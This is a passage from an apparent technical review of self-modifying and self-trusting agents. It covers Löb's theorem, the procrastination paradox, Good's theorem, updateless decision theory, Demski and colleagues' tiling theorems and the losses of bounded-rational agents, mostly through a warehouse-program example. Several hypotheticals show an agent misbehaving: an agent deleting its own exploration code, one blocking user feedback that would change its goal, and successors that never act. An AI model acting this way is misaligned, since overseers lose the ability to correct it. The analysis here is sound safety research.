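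Whether the arrangement is safe depends on whether the original axioms are true. Weaver proves that if they are, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that one is assertible. Consistency isn't enough. Weaver's counterexample takes ordinary arithmetic and adds the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting axioms are consistent by Gödel's theorem, but the enlarged system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible, and a machine following the box rule would act on it. A false axiom about trucks can also be consistent, so it poses the same problem.

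Permission to act on one conclusion still does not come close to permission to let another agent act, because the first agent would have to vouch for every judgement the other will ever make. As one option, Weaver considers forbidding the successor to act and using it only as an assistant that proves theorems. For a self-modifying program, this could mean barring it from rewriting some of its code.

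Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted successors that can act, and found two partial ways around the obstacle. According to Weaver, both produce an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and no agent's logic falls below a fixed strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", and offers a similar one.

In Weaver's version, the first agent may act if it can prove that the action makes success assertible to depth κ₁. Depth 1 means that success is assertible, depth 2 that it is assertible that success is assertible, and so on. The second agent has to meet the same condition with κ₂, the third with κ₃, and each κ is one larger than the next. The first agent loses one layer of "assertible" when it reasons about the second, and the difference between κ₁ and κ₂ makes up for the loss. The axioms never give any κ a value. If κ₁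 were 10, the sequence would run out after ten steps, as it did with T₁₀. No sequence of ordinary whole numbers can decrease by one forever, but the axioms are still consistent, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and any finite number of them can be satisfied together. The κs therefore behave like numbers larger than every ordinary number. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem as posed has any standard solution.

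### Putting the job off forever

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose the warehouse program has to test the sprinkler valve one night, and any night will do. Each night it may run the test or leave it to the next night's version, provided it can prove that the test will happen eventually. Suppose also that its logic lets it infer that anything its successors prove is true. Tonight it reasons that tomorrow's version will either run the test or put it off, and will put it off only if it has proved that the test will happen. Since it trusts that proof, it concludes that the test will happen either way and doesn't run it tonight. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever tests the valve.

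In the procrastination paradox, an agent that trusts its successors without restriction can prove that a job will get done although no version of the agent ever does it. Fallenstein and Soares treat this as the counterpart of the Löbian obstacle, where an agent has too little trust to approve an exact copy of itself.

A deadline removes the paradox. If the program must test the valve by the thirtieth night, the version running that night can't defer. The version before it can infer this, and the same reasoning extends back to the first night. A countdown from any ordinary number has the same effect.

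Weaver's κs provide no such countdown, since they never reach zero. Weaver requires the first agent to prove that the second will act in some way, but activating a third agent counts as an action, so the formal conditions allow each agent to do nothing except activate the next. Each would have proved that success is assertible to the required depth, but the system has no rule for getting from "assertible" back to "true", so there would be no contradiction if success never came. A designer using this construction would have to impose a deadline separately.

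### A successor that sees more than its parent

So far the parent and its successor have reasoned from the same facts. In an open world, the successor will learn things its parent didn't know, and may have been built to do so. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend their formalism to environments that are deterministic but partly unknown to the agent.

Suppose the successor will have a camera over aisle 4. If the camera shows the aisle blocked, the successor will add "aisle 4 is blocked" to its premises and prove that robot 12 should go round by aisle 6. The parent has no camera and can't prove that the aisle is blocked, so it can't reproduce this proof even in principle. It can still approve the successor if it can prove in general that every premise the successor adds based on the camera is true. The parent then needs to trust both the successor's logic and its observations.

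The first is the Löbian problem again. The second is an empirical matter, and a parent can prove it only from an axiom about cameras. Schmidhuber's machine, for example, has an instruction that turns the current contents of its memory into a theorem, so sensor readings can enter its proofs directly. But the theorem will be something like "these four bits read 1001". To conclude that an aisle is blocked, the machine also needs an environment axiom about what produces such readings, and a cobweb on the lens could make that axiom false.

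If the observations are true, though, the parent can easily accept a better-informed successor, because logical reasoning is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a proof. Whatever the parent has proved about sending robots down aisle 6 still follows after the successor learns a thousand new facts.

This property also lets an agent take suggestions from a source it doesn't trust. One component proposes actions and another checks them. The proposer can be a buggy search routine or even an enemy, because the checker approves an action only if it has a proof that the action works. The proof's validity doesn't depend on the information behind the suggestion or the reason for making it.

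### Why a high expected value can mislead

New facts can lower a high expected value, although they can't invalidate a valid proof. Because probability is not monotonic in this way, the checker's job can no longer be separated from the proposer's.

The discussion under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's announcement gives this as the reason the separation fails for agents that judge actions by expected utility. For example, suppose the checker approves any action with an expected payout of at least $20, and one action pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The checker can't see the coin, so it calculates 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30 and approves. But the proposer can see the coin and suggests the action only when the coin has landed tails. So whenever the checker approves the action, it gets $10 instead of the $30 it expected.

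The checker is right that the average over all flips of the coin is $30, but it approves the action only on the flips that the proposer has selected. In the logical case, the checker could ignore the source of a suggestion. Here the source matters because the suggestion is evidence about the coin.

One repair is to have the checker calculate the expected payout given that the proposer made the suggestion. If the checker knows that the proposer makes it only on tails, the expected payout is $10 and the checker refuses. Suppose instead that the checker assigns probability q to the proposer being honest and making the suggestion only on heads, and 1 − q to it being hostile and making the suggestion only on tails. Both types speak up equally often, so on hearing the suggestion the checker expects 50q + 10(1 − q) dollars, which is at least $20 when q is at least one quarter. The decision now depends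 on a guess about the proposer's motives, which the checker didn't need when working with proofs.

Another repair is to ensure the checker knows everything relevant that the proposer knows. The checker would then look at the coin and refuse on tails. But this excludes the successor with the new camera, whose whole advantage is that it knows more than its parent.

Both repairs are hacks, because they give the right answer for the coin by assuming knowledge that a parent usually lacks when it builds something more capable than itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe their extension to probabilistic environments as "very crude". Even the $20 threshold is a stopgap, because an agent that accepts anything above a fixed level may settle for a poor successor when a much better one is available. According to the announcement of their paper, this kind of criterion is too weak, maximisation is impossible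 for an agent with limited resources, and Schmidhuber's rule for switching programs is underspecified. The paper leaves open which basic decision rule a self-modifying agent should use when it has to reason with probabilities.

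## Can an agent trust a successor by expected utility instead of proof?

An agent that maximises expected utility often has good reason to trust a successor that knows more, as long as the successor has the same goal and starts from the same probabilities. The basic argument is Good's theorem, of which the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the philosopher Janina Hosiasson with proving the result in 1931.

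### What a better-informed self is worth

According to Good's theorem, an agent never expects to do worse by collecting free information before it chooses. For example, a parent agent might have to choose between the earlier coin bet, which pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, and a sure $20. If the parent can't see the coin, it expects $30 from the bet and takes it. A successor that can see the coin takes the bet on heads and the $20 on tails, which averages 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $20 = $35. The parent therefore expects to gain $5 by leaving the choice to the successor, even though it can't predict what the successor will choose.

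In general, let a stand for the available actions, e for the pieces of evidence the agent might receive, P for its present probabilities and u(a) for the utility of taking action a. Then

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)].

The left side is the agent's expected utility if it learns e before choosing, and the right side is its expected utility if it chooses now. The proof uses the fact that an action's overall expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each piece of evidence, weighted by how likely that evidence is. An informed agent can pick the best action for each piece of evidence, so it does at least as well in every case as an agent stuck with one action. The two sides are equal when no evidence would change the choice. If the sure alternative were $5, the successor would take the bet whether the coin showed heads or tails, so seeing the coin would not raise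 its expected utility.

The untrusted proposer in the earlier coin example also saw the coin, but it did not choose by the agent's utility function, so the theorem gave the agent no reason to rely on it.

Under the theorem, information improves the result on average, but true information can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8 units of utility. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7. Someone who learns that it isn't raining expects 10 from going out, but if they go out and it is windy, they get 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether it is raining still raises expected utility from 8 to about 9.3, because it gives a one-third chance of staying in for 8 and a two-thirds chance of going out for an average of 10.

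### When free information does harm

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayesian conditioning. Looking must be free, so a successor that charged $6 to look at the coin would not be worth consulting. Looking must also not affect the events the agent is betting on. Finally, the agent must learn which one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true.

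That last condition is stronger than it seems. Ahmed and Salow's *Don’t Look Now* describes a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is even, or the same for a bet on odd. Before looking, she would buy neither. After looking, she considers "even" twice as likely as "odd", so she buys the bet on even and loses. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand points, so a free look is certain to cost her 60 cents.

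Her possible pieces of evidence overlap, and she can't tell exactly which one she has received. If she knew that her evidence was "52 to 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53. A program can avoid this problem by conditioning on the exact output of its sensor, because two different outputs can't both occur.

Agents that don't maximise expected utility can also have reason to avoid information. Many people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million, but also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this combination. Suppose the prizes depend on a number drawn from 1 to 100, and a person with these preferences can find out whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, both decisions become the same choice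 between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. In at least one of the two cases, she will then be willing to choose what she now rejects, so Ahmed and Salow conclude that she should refuse to find out. They add that many decision theories for Knightian uncertainty have the same consequence. An agent using one of those theories might distrust a successor simply because the successor will know more.

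Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle that neither counterexample refutes. A rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. It doesn't have to learn the answer itself, since it could program a computer to take the bet if the coin is heads and the $20 if it is tails. Having this option can't hurt, because one of the possible programs takes the bet either way.

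This principle justifies building a successor whose every response the parent has chosen in advance. But a useful successor works out responses that its parent could not, so the parent has to trust the successor's choices as well as its information.

### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over

A parent agent that relies on a successor's choices has to reason about the successor's beliefs, and proof-based agents run into the Löbian obstacle when they do this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

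The natural probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would be that if a system can prove "if I give A a probability of at least 90 percent, then A is true", it can also prove A. Armstrong's counterexample uses a contradiction such as "0 = 1". Suppose the system knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can disprove "0 = 1", so it gives the negation a probability close to 1, and it knows that it does. It can therefore prove that it gives "0 = 1" a probability below 90 percent. A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so the system can prove "if I give '0 = 1' a probability of at least 90 percent, then 0 = 1". If the probabilistic version held, the system could also prove that 0 = 1, which no consistent system can do.

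This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary proof system, because such a system can't prove the corresponding fact about itself, that it never proves "0 = 1". The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails when translated into probabilistic terms. It relies on the step from "T proves L" to "T proves that it proves L". A probabilistic reasoner knows its own probabilities only approximately, so its version of this step loses a little certainty. The loss can be made arbitrarily small, but the proof works only if the loss is zero.

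Armstrong's result removes one reason to think that probabilistic agents can't trust each other, but it doesn't show that they can. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not offer a positive tiling result.

### Acting as one would have committed to act

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This definition depends on which modifications are possible, since an agent might leave a successor alone only because all the available changes are bad. The definition also applies to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system. The theorems concern an agent's trust in itself at other moments. Demski's research statement for a mentoring programme, MATS's *Abram Demski*, describes this as the simpler case, but already a difficult one.

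An agent that updates on everything it learns can fail to trust even its own future self. In the counterfactual mugging thought experiment, a perfect predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, compared with $0 for refusing, so the agent would rewrite itself to pay. Without that rewrite, once it sees heads and updates, it refuses because paying would only lose it $10. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that what an agent receives on tails doesn't depend on what it would have done on heads.

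Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids the conflict. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face, so it pays Omega the $10. It keeps using its original probabilities, p, and uses its observations only to identify which decision it is making.

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to one observation at a time. If π* is the agent's policy and o is what it observes, then

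π*(o) = the action a that maximises Eₚ[u | π*(o) = a].

The condition π*(o) = a means "I respond to o with a". The agent may be unsure how it responds to other observations, and this can lead it to choose badly. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to choosing green in the other round, pressing green is worth 10q dollars and red 5(1 − q). For q below one third it presses red, and it may do so in both rounds. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once and picks green for both rounds.

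### Three tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues treat a policy as a table with one action for each possible observation. A self-modifying action overwrites entries in the table. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to take a soldering iron to its own circuits. For every self-modifying policy, they construct an "effective policy" that uses these counterparts and has the new entries in its table from the start. Everitt and colleagues use a similar replacement in their proof.

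Theorem 1 shows that, assuming only Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Policy Fairness means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. The effective policy therefore has the same expected utility as the original, so self-modification gains nothing. But this agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so there is no later decision for it to trust. Demski and colleagues want a theorem that respects what they call the Vingean Principle, that an agent may not be able to predict what the agent it trusts will do.

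Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0, which makes decisions one at a time, and adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's own action in the same situation. The agent with the buttons violates this assumption when it expects red, because pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green looks worse. Under Policy Coordination, the harmless twin of a self-modifying action looks at least as good as the action itself, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem too, because they say the agent's trust in itself comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

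Theorem 3 has the same conclusion, but its assumptions require the agent to reason about how it makes decisions. Suppose that on Monday the warehouse program can install a patch that will make Tuesday's program send robot 12 through aisle 6 if a scanner reports that aisle 4 is blocked. In the table, "the best pair" means the best combination of an ordinary action on Monday and a response to the blocked aisle on Tuesday.

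| Assumption | What it means for the patch |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | The patch fixes one response to one other observation, and that response is not itself a rewrite |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Installing the patch is worth as much as pretending to install it, given that Tuesday's program would choose aisle 6 anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Monday's program expects at least as much from "the Tuesday half of the best pair, whatever that is" as from the best pair itself |
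| Action Coordination | Monday's program is certain that the Tuesday response that looks best on its own is also the Tuesday half of the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | Monday's program is certain that Tuesday's program will use UDT 1.0, though it may not know what Tuesday's program will do |

The proof compares the patch with the best ordinary action available on Monday.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the patch is worth as much as pretending to install it, given that robot 12 will take aisle 6 on Tuesday.
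2. Pretending is an ordinary action, so this value can't be higher than the value of the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, Monday's program expects at least as much if it knows the Tuesday response only as "the Tuesday half of the best pair".
4. By Action Coordination, that is the response that looks best to Tuesday's program on its own.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, Tuesday's program will choose that response anyway, so the condition adds no information. All that remains is the value of the best ordinary action on Monday, and the patch can't be worth more.

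Monday's program never has to predict which aisle Tuesday's program will choose. This is an improvement over having to prove in advance that each of a successor's actions is good.

### How much do the assumptions give away?

Both fairness assumptions rule out a world that rewards or punishes an agent for its inner workings, for example by charging higher prices to programs written in C++. Every tiling theorem needs an assumption of this kind, since otherwise the environment could punish agents for leaving themselves unchanged. Policy Fairness is more permissive than modification-independence in that it counts Omega as fair. Omega reacts to what the agent would do as well as to its outward actions, but ignores how the agent reaches its decisions.

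Faith in Joint Argmax is much harder to accept, because it requires Monday's program to predict correctly how good Tuesday's choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Suppose the best pair would get 950 orders out on time and the patch would get out 930. If Monday's program predicts 950 from Tuesday's unknown choice, it leaves Tuesday's program alone. If it predicts only 920, it installs the patch, and 20 fewer orders go out on time than if it had left Tuesday's program to find the better option. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

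The assumption also allows the program to be too optimistic. Even if the program expects 1,000 orders from Tuesday's choice, the theorem still applies and the program still declines the patch. So the theorem can show that an agent is content with its later self, but not that the later self will do well.

The modifications are also very limited. Each one is certain to work and replaces one of the agent's responses with an action specified in advance. A normal software update may change thousands of responses and fail halfway through. Demski and colleagues think they can relax the one-response limit considerably, but they expect some limits to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

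The most important omission is a successor whose actions the parent can't predict. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier attempt at a similar theorem, shows why this matters. Suppose an environment rewards an agent for performing the "hamster dance", and the agent isn't sure of the steps but another policy would perform them correctly. If the agent can compute that policy's next move, it can copy the move and keep its own way of making decisions. Otherwise, it has a reason to hand over control, even though the environment is fair.

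The warehouse program is in the same position when someone offers it a better route planner. Theorem 3 shows that the program has no reason to replace its own unknown choices with a known one. But self-improvement usually involves replacing them with the unknown choices of a better planner, and the theorem doesn't show when the program should do that.

### Uncertainty about one's own computations

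In Theorem 3, the agent also has to form expectations about its own expectations. The warehouse program's code determines what it will do with tomorrow's 900 orders, but the program won't have the answer until it has run the calculation. Demski and colleagues call this computational uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

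Christiano and colleagues (2013) developed a theory of probability for reasoners that have beliefs about their own beliefs. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post introducing the idea, presents it as a new approach to the Löbian obstacle. Self-knowledge can produce paradoxes, as with the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 30 percent". If a reasoner gives it 30 percent, it is false, and if the reasoner gives it 29 percent, it is true. A reasoner that knew its own probabilities exactly would know whether the sentence was true, so it could not consistently keep either number. Christiano and colleagues let the reasoner know its own probabilities as precisely as it likes, but not exactly. It can then give the sentence almost exactly 30 percent without knowing whether its exact probability is below 30 percent.

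This could give Theorem 3's nested expectations a consistent meaning, and Demski and colleagues say that working within the theory would improve their result. But the theory is not computationally feasible for any real agent.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is closer to something a machine could do. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and revises them as it calculates. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker who has already finished a calculation can always win bets against someone who hasn't. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with an efficiently computable strategy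 can keep making money from the reasoner without limit. A reasoner that meets this standard gradually learns to predict its own computations, which helps justify the kind of self-knowledge that Theorem 3 assumes.

However, logical induction fits badly with UDT. A UDT agent keeps acting on its original probabilities, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. The warehouse program would be bound by commitments it made when it had worked out almost nothing about its own code.

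Demski and colleagues look for a solution in a variant of counterfactual mugging where Omega's coin is biased and the agent sees some practice flips before the real one. If Omega takes those flips into account when considering what the agent would have done, the agent should use them too, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. A UDT agent therefore acts as if it had updated when that serves its original goal. Demski and colleagues want an agent's own thinking to count in the same way as the practice flips. They suggest extra conditions on logical induction that might achieve this, but leave the tiling theorem for such an agent as a conjecture.

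### Trust that improves with experience

A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens some of the assumptions by allowing the agent to misjudge its future choices. If Monday's program underestimates the value of Tuesday's choice by ε, it will prefer a patch by at most ε. In the example above, the program underestimated the value of Tuesday's choice by 30 orders and preferred the patch by 10, which is within that bound. The paper also shows that, under suitable conditions, an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly learns to estimate its choices better, and its average preference for self-modification falls to zero.

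The program can keep making mistakes even if its average error approaches zero. Suppose it misjudges its future choice by 30 orders on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After 1,000 days its average error is only 0.12 orders a day, and the average continues to approach zero as the mistakes become rarer. That is acceptable if each mistake affects only one day's deliveries, but much less reassuring if one of them leads the program to install a rewrite that it can't undo.

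The strongest version of the result requires the agent to try every relevant combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, while exploring less and less frequently. The argument in *Probabilistic Tiling* fails for an agent that sometimes explores instead of choosing the best action. The newer result avoids this problem because exploration becomes too rare to affect the average. It still assumes fairness and changes to a single response, and each combination of actions must keep the same average payoff over time. It doesn't apply to an agent that gets only one chance.

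Demski has also removed the assumption that rewrites always work. *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (January 2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This better describes a machine that can be damaged by ordinary events, such as a robot hitting a server rack. The paper grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that different instances of a UDT agent might communicate, according to the writing notes in abramdemski (2025). Demski considers it an incremental improvement.

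## What if the agent's model or reasoning is wrong?

An agent with a faulty model or careless reasoning may accept rewrites that a perfect agent would refuse. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak work out how much such an agent can lose. They keep Everitt and colleagues' 2016 model, including modification-independence, and assume no outsider can correct the agent. They relax Theorem 16's assumption of perfect rationality in four ways.

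### Four imperfections and what they cost

The table gives losses from step t onwards, without discounting them back to step 1. In the examples, the correct discount factor is 0.99, so a perfect score at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points.

| Imperfection | Size of the fault | Most the agent can lose from step t on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | The first choice is within ε of the best | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 1: 10 points by step 230, all 100 by step 460 |
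| Wrong utility function | Each step's score is off by at most ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 2 points |
| Wrong world model | The probability of any next percept or set of percepts is off by at most ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.005: 66 points |
| Wrong discounting | The agent uses γ instead of a larger γ* | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where a reward k steps away has half its weight for the agent | γ = 0.9, γ* = 0.99: 87 points |

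Only the first bound depends on t. Suppose the warehouse program accepts any policy worth within 1 point of the best one available on day 1. One such policy does perfect work for 459 days and then installs a successor that does nothing. The program accepts it because, valued from day 1, all the work after day 459 is worth 100 × 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.99 points. On day 460 the program loses all 100 points it could still have earned. Heavier discounting allows a total loss sooner, by step 45 if γ is 0.9 and the tolerance is 1 percent of the maximum.

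The program has still lost less than 1 point by its own discounted standard. The result is worrying only if the program's designers care about day 460 as much as day 1, and chose discounting because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Tětek and colleagues think this would usually be the case.

The first bound is also an average over possible outcomes, so an unlucky agent can lose far more. If there is a 1 percent chance of a flood on day 1, the program may choose a successor that gives up forever after a flood. That successor loses 99 points in one case out of a hundred, or 0.99 on average, which is within the tolerance.

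Tětek and colleagues contrast these agents with ones that can't rewrite themselves, whose loss they say stays at ε. Their proof assumes this, but a good choice on day 1 doesn't guarantee it. A fixed policy can also include an instruction to stop work on day 460, and it would look just as good on day 1. The exponential growth comes from checking the agent only once, with a measure that discounts the future. Self-modification matters because a rewrite can discard whatever procedure kept later choices within 1 point of the best. An acceptance test could prevent the growth by comparing each successor with the best policy available on the day it takes over, if anyone can make that comparison.

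The other three losses stay constant because the agent keeps choosing what is best by the same faulty standard and rejects any rewrite that is worse by that standard. But a constant loss can be large. An agent with γ at 0.9 is indifferent between perfect scores for six or seven days followed by zeros forever, and zeros for those days followed by perfect scores forever. At the correct 0.99, the first option is worth about 6 points and the second about 94. A wrong utility function causes a smaller loss here. If the program scores two actions at 0.99 when one is worth 1 and the other 0.98, it may pick the worse one every day and lose 2 points in total.

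### How large an advantage a rewrite needs

The loss from a wrong world model follows from the simulation lemma, a result in reinforcement learning that compares a policy's value in the real environment with its value in a model. Let δ be the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the model's transition probabilities and the real ones. If a belt jams on 1.5 percent of its runs and the model's figure is 1 percent, the probabilities of jamming and of not jamming are each off by 0.005, so δ is 0.01.

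Let r(s) be the score in state s, which both versions get right. With P for the true probabilities and P̂ for the model's, the two values are

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′)V(s′) and V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s, s′)V̂(s′),

where each sum runs over the possible next states s′. Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state.

1. Subtracting gives V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s, s′) − P̂(s, s′)]V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s, s′)[V(s′) − V̂(s′)].
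2. In the first sum, the model has put δ/2 of the probability on the wrong states. Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so this sum is at most δ/(2(1 − γ)).
3. The second sum is an average of gaps, so it is at most D.
4. Therefore D ≤ γδ/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ γδ/(2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0099/0.0002 = 49.5 on a scale of 100. A small error at each step can therefore put a policy's estimated value off by nearly half the scale.

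*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the standard bound overstates the possible error because it lets the model misplace the same probability repeatedly. The paper's exact bound is 33.1 points. The error would reach that bound if the warehouse had a 1 in 200 chance each day of closing for good and the program's model left this out. The program would then value perfect service at 100 points when it is really worth 66.9.

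When the program compares a new policy with its current one, the model's estimate may be too high for the new policy and too low for the current one. A rewrite is therefore certain to be an improvement only if its modelled advantage is more than twice the largest possible error. This threshold is 99 points under the standard bound and 66.2 under the exact one. Almost no rewrite could meet either threshold, since no policy is worth more than 100 points. To guarantee that a modelled gain of 1 point is real, δ would have to be below about 0.0001.

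This is a worst case, and errors partly cancel when the old and new policies lead through the same states. But randomness alone doesn't guarantee that errors cancel, because an agent that maximises tends to choose actions whose prospects its model overestimates. Tětek and colleagues construct an environment in which independent random errors cause an average loss of at least a sixteenth of their worst-case bound.

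If each rewrite looks better than the last according to one fixed model, the final policy also looks better than the first, so the total real loss is at most twice the model's error, regardless of the number of rewrites. Losses can accumulate if the program replaces its model between rewrites and compares each proposal only with its current policy. Each comparison then has its own error, so thirty apparent improvements can each cause a small real loss.

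*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a version of the lemma that weights each error by how often the policy visits the state where it occurs. This usually makes the bound much smaller for a policy with a long record. But a rewrite may send robots into situations that the old policy avoided, where nobody has measured the error. Both the standard lemma and the bound of Tětek and colleagues require a limit on the error everywhere the agent might go, and in an open world no amount of data from normal operation can establish that limit.

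### When more data doesn't help

A program that doesn't know which of its candidate models is true can often find out by collecting data, provided the true model is among them. If it isn't, the program is misspecified and can become certain of something false, however much data it collects.

Suppose the conveyor belt jams on 1 percent of its runs by day and 9 percent at night, when the loading bay is cold, but the program assumes the rate is constant. If it runs the belt equally often by day and by night, its estimate settles at 5 percent. It then moves all belt work to the night, when the aisles are emptier, expecting 5 percent of runs to jam. Its estimate eventually rises to the true night rate of 9 percent. It applies that estimate to daytime runs too, so it replaces the belt with carts, which fail 6 percent of the time. Running the belt by day would have been more reliable than using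 the carts or running the belt at night, but the program no longer has any data that could show this.

Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, describe an equilibrium that such an agent can reach. Its policy is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs are concentrated on the models closest to the truth in the situations that this policy produces. They define closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. In one of their examples, a worker doesn't realise that layoffs are more common when new jobs are scarce, so she becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low. In another, an investor doesn't notice that she tends to invest most when productivity is low, so she concludes that investment pays badly in general and invests too little.

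An agent's beliefs don't always settle. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) reviews work on beliefs that cycle endlessly, and on a spiral in which an overconfident agent's actions produce data that strengthen its mistake. Changing the learning rule doesn't always help. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) gives an example in which Bayes' rule leads to certainty about the wrong state, while a more conservative rule gets closer to the truth. If one number in the example is changed, Bayes' rule finds the true state and the conservative rule stops at a probability of 17/24.

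### Errors that a rewrite makes permanent

Even an agent with the true model on its list may never identify it. AIXI, the idealised learning agent, gives some probability to every computable environment, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that its starting probabilities can lock it into almost any behaviour. Suppose the warehouse program is 99 percent sure that using aisle 6 would close the warehouse forever. Its usual routine is worth 50 points and trying aisle 6 is worth at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 point, so it stays away. While it stays away, it observes the same things whether or not aisle 6 is safe, so the 99 percent never changes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows more generally that, whatever positive probabilities an agent starts with, maximising expected reward doesn't make it explore enough to guarantee that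 it eventually acts optimally in every environment.

Designers can require extra exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions as a remedy for AIXI. The agent draws one model at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that model were true, and then draws again. Demski and Garrabrant point out that exploration may be the only source of data about some actions.

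But a realistic agent may remove this exploration, as Everitt and colleagues warned. Suppose the program tries random routes on one day in a hundred and loses 40 orders each time, or 0.4 orders a day on average. If it is sure that no better route exists, it expects to gain 0.4 orders a day by deleting the exploration code, and the goal-preservation theorem gives it no reason to keep that code. If a route through aisle 6 would add 30 orders a day, deleting the code loses those orders permanently.

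The program isn't always wrong to stop. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that explore enough to become optimal, in the long run, in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action it has neglected might always lead to a rare opportunity. If no course of action gives nearly maximal rewards forever, then with probability 1 the agent either gets destroyed or ends up unable to reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues propose instead an agent that lets a mentor explore for it, asking for help when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run this agent does at least as well as the mentor, which is a weaker guarantee than optimality but a safer one to pursue in a dangerous world.

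An agent can also stop learning what its goal should be. If user feedback replaces the agent's utility function, the agent has a reason to block that feedback. One solution is to give the agent a fixed goal of doing what its users want, but leave it uncertain about what they want. Feedback is then evidence about what users want, and by Good's theorem the agent expects to benefit from it.

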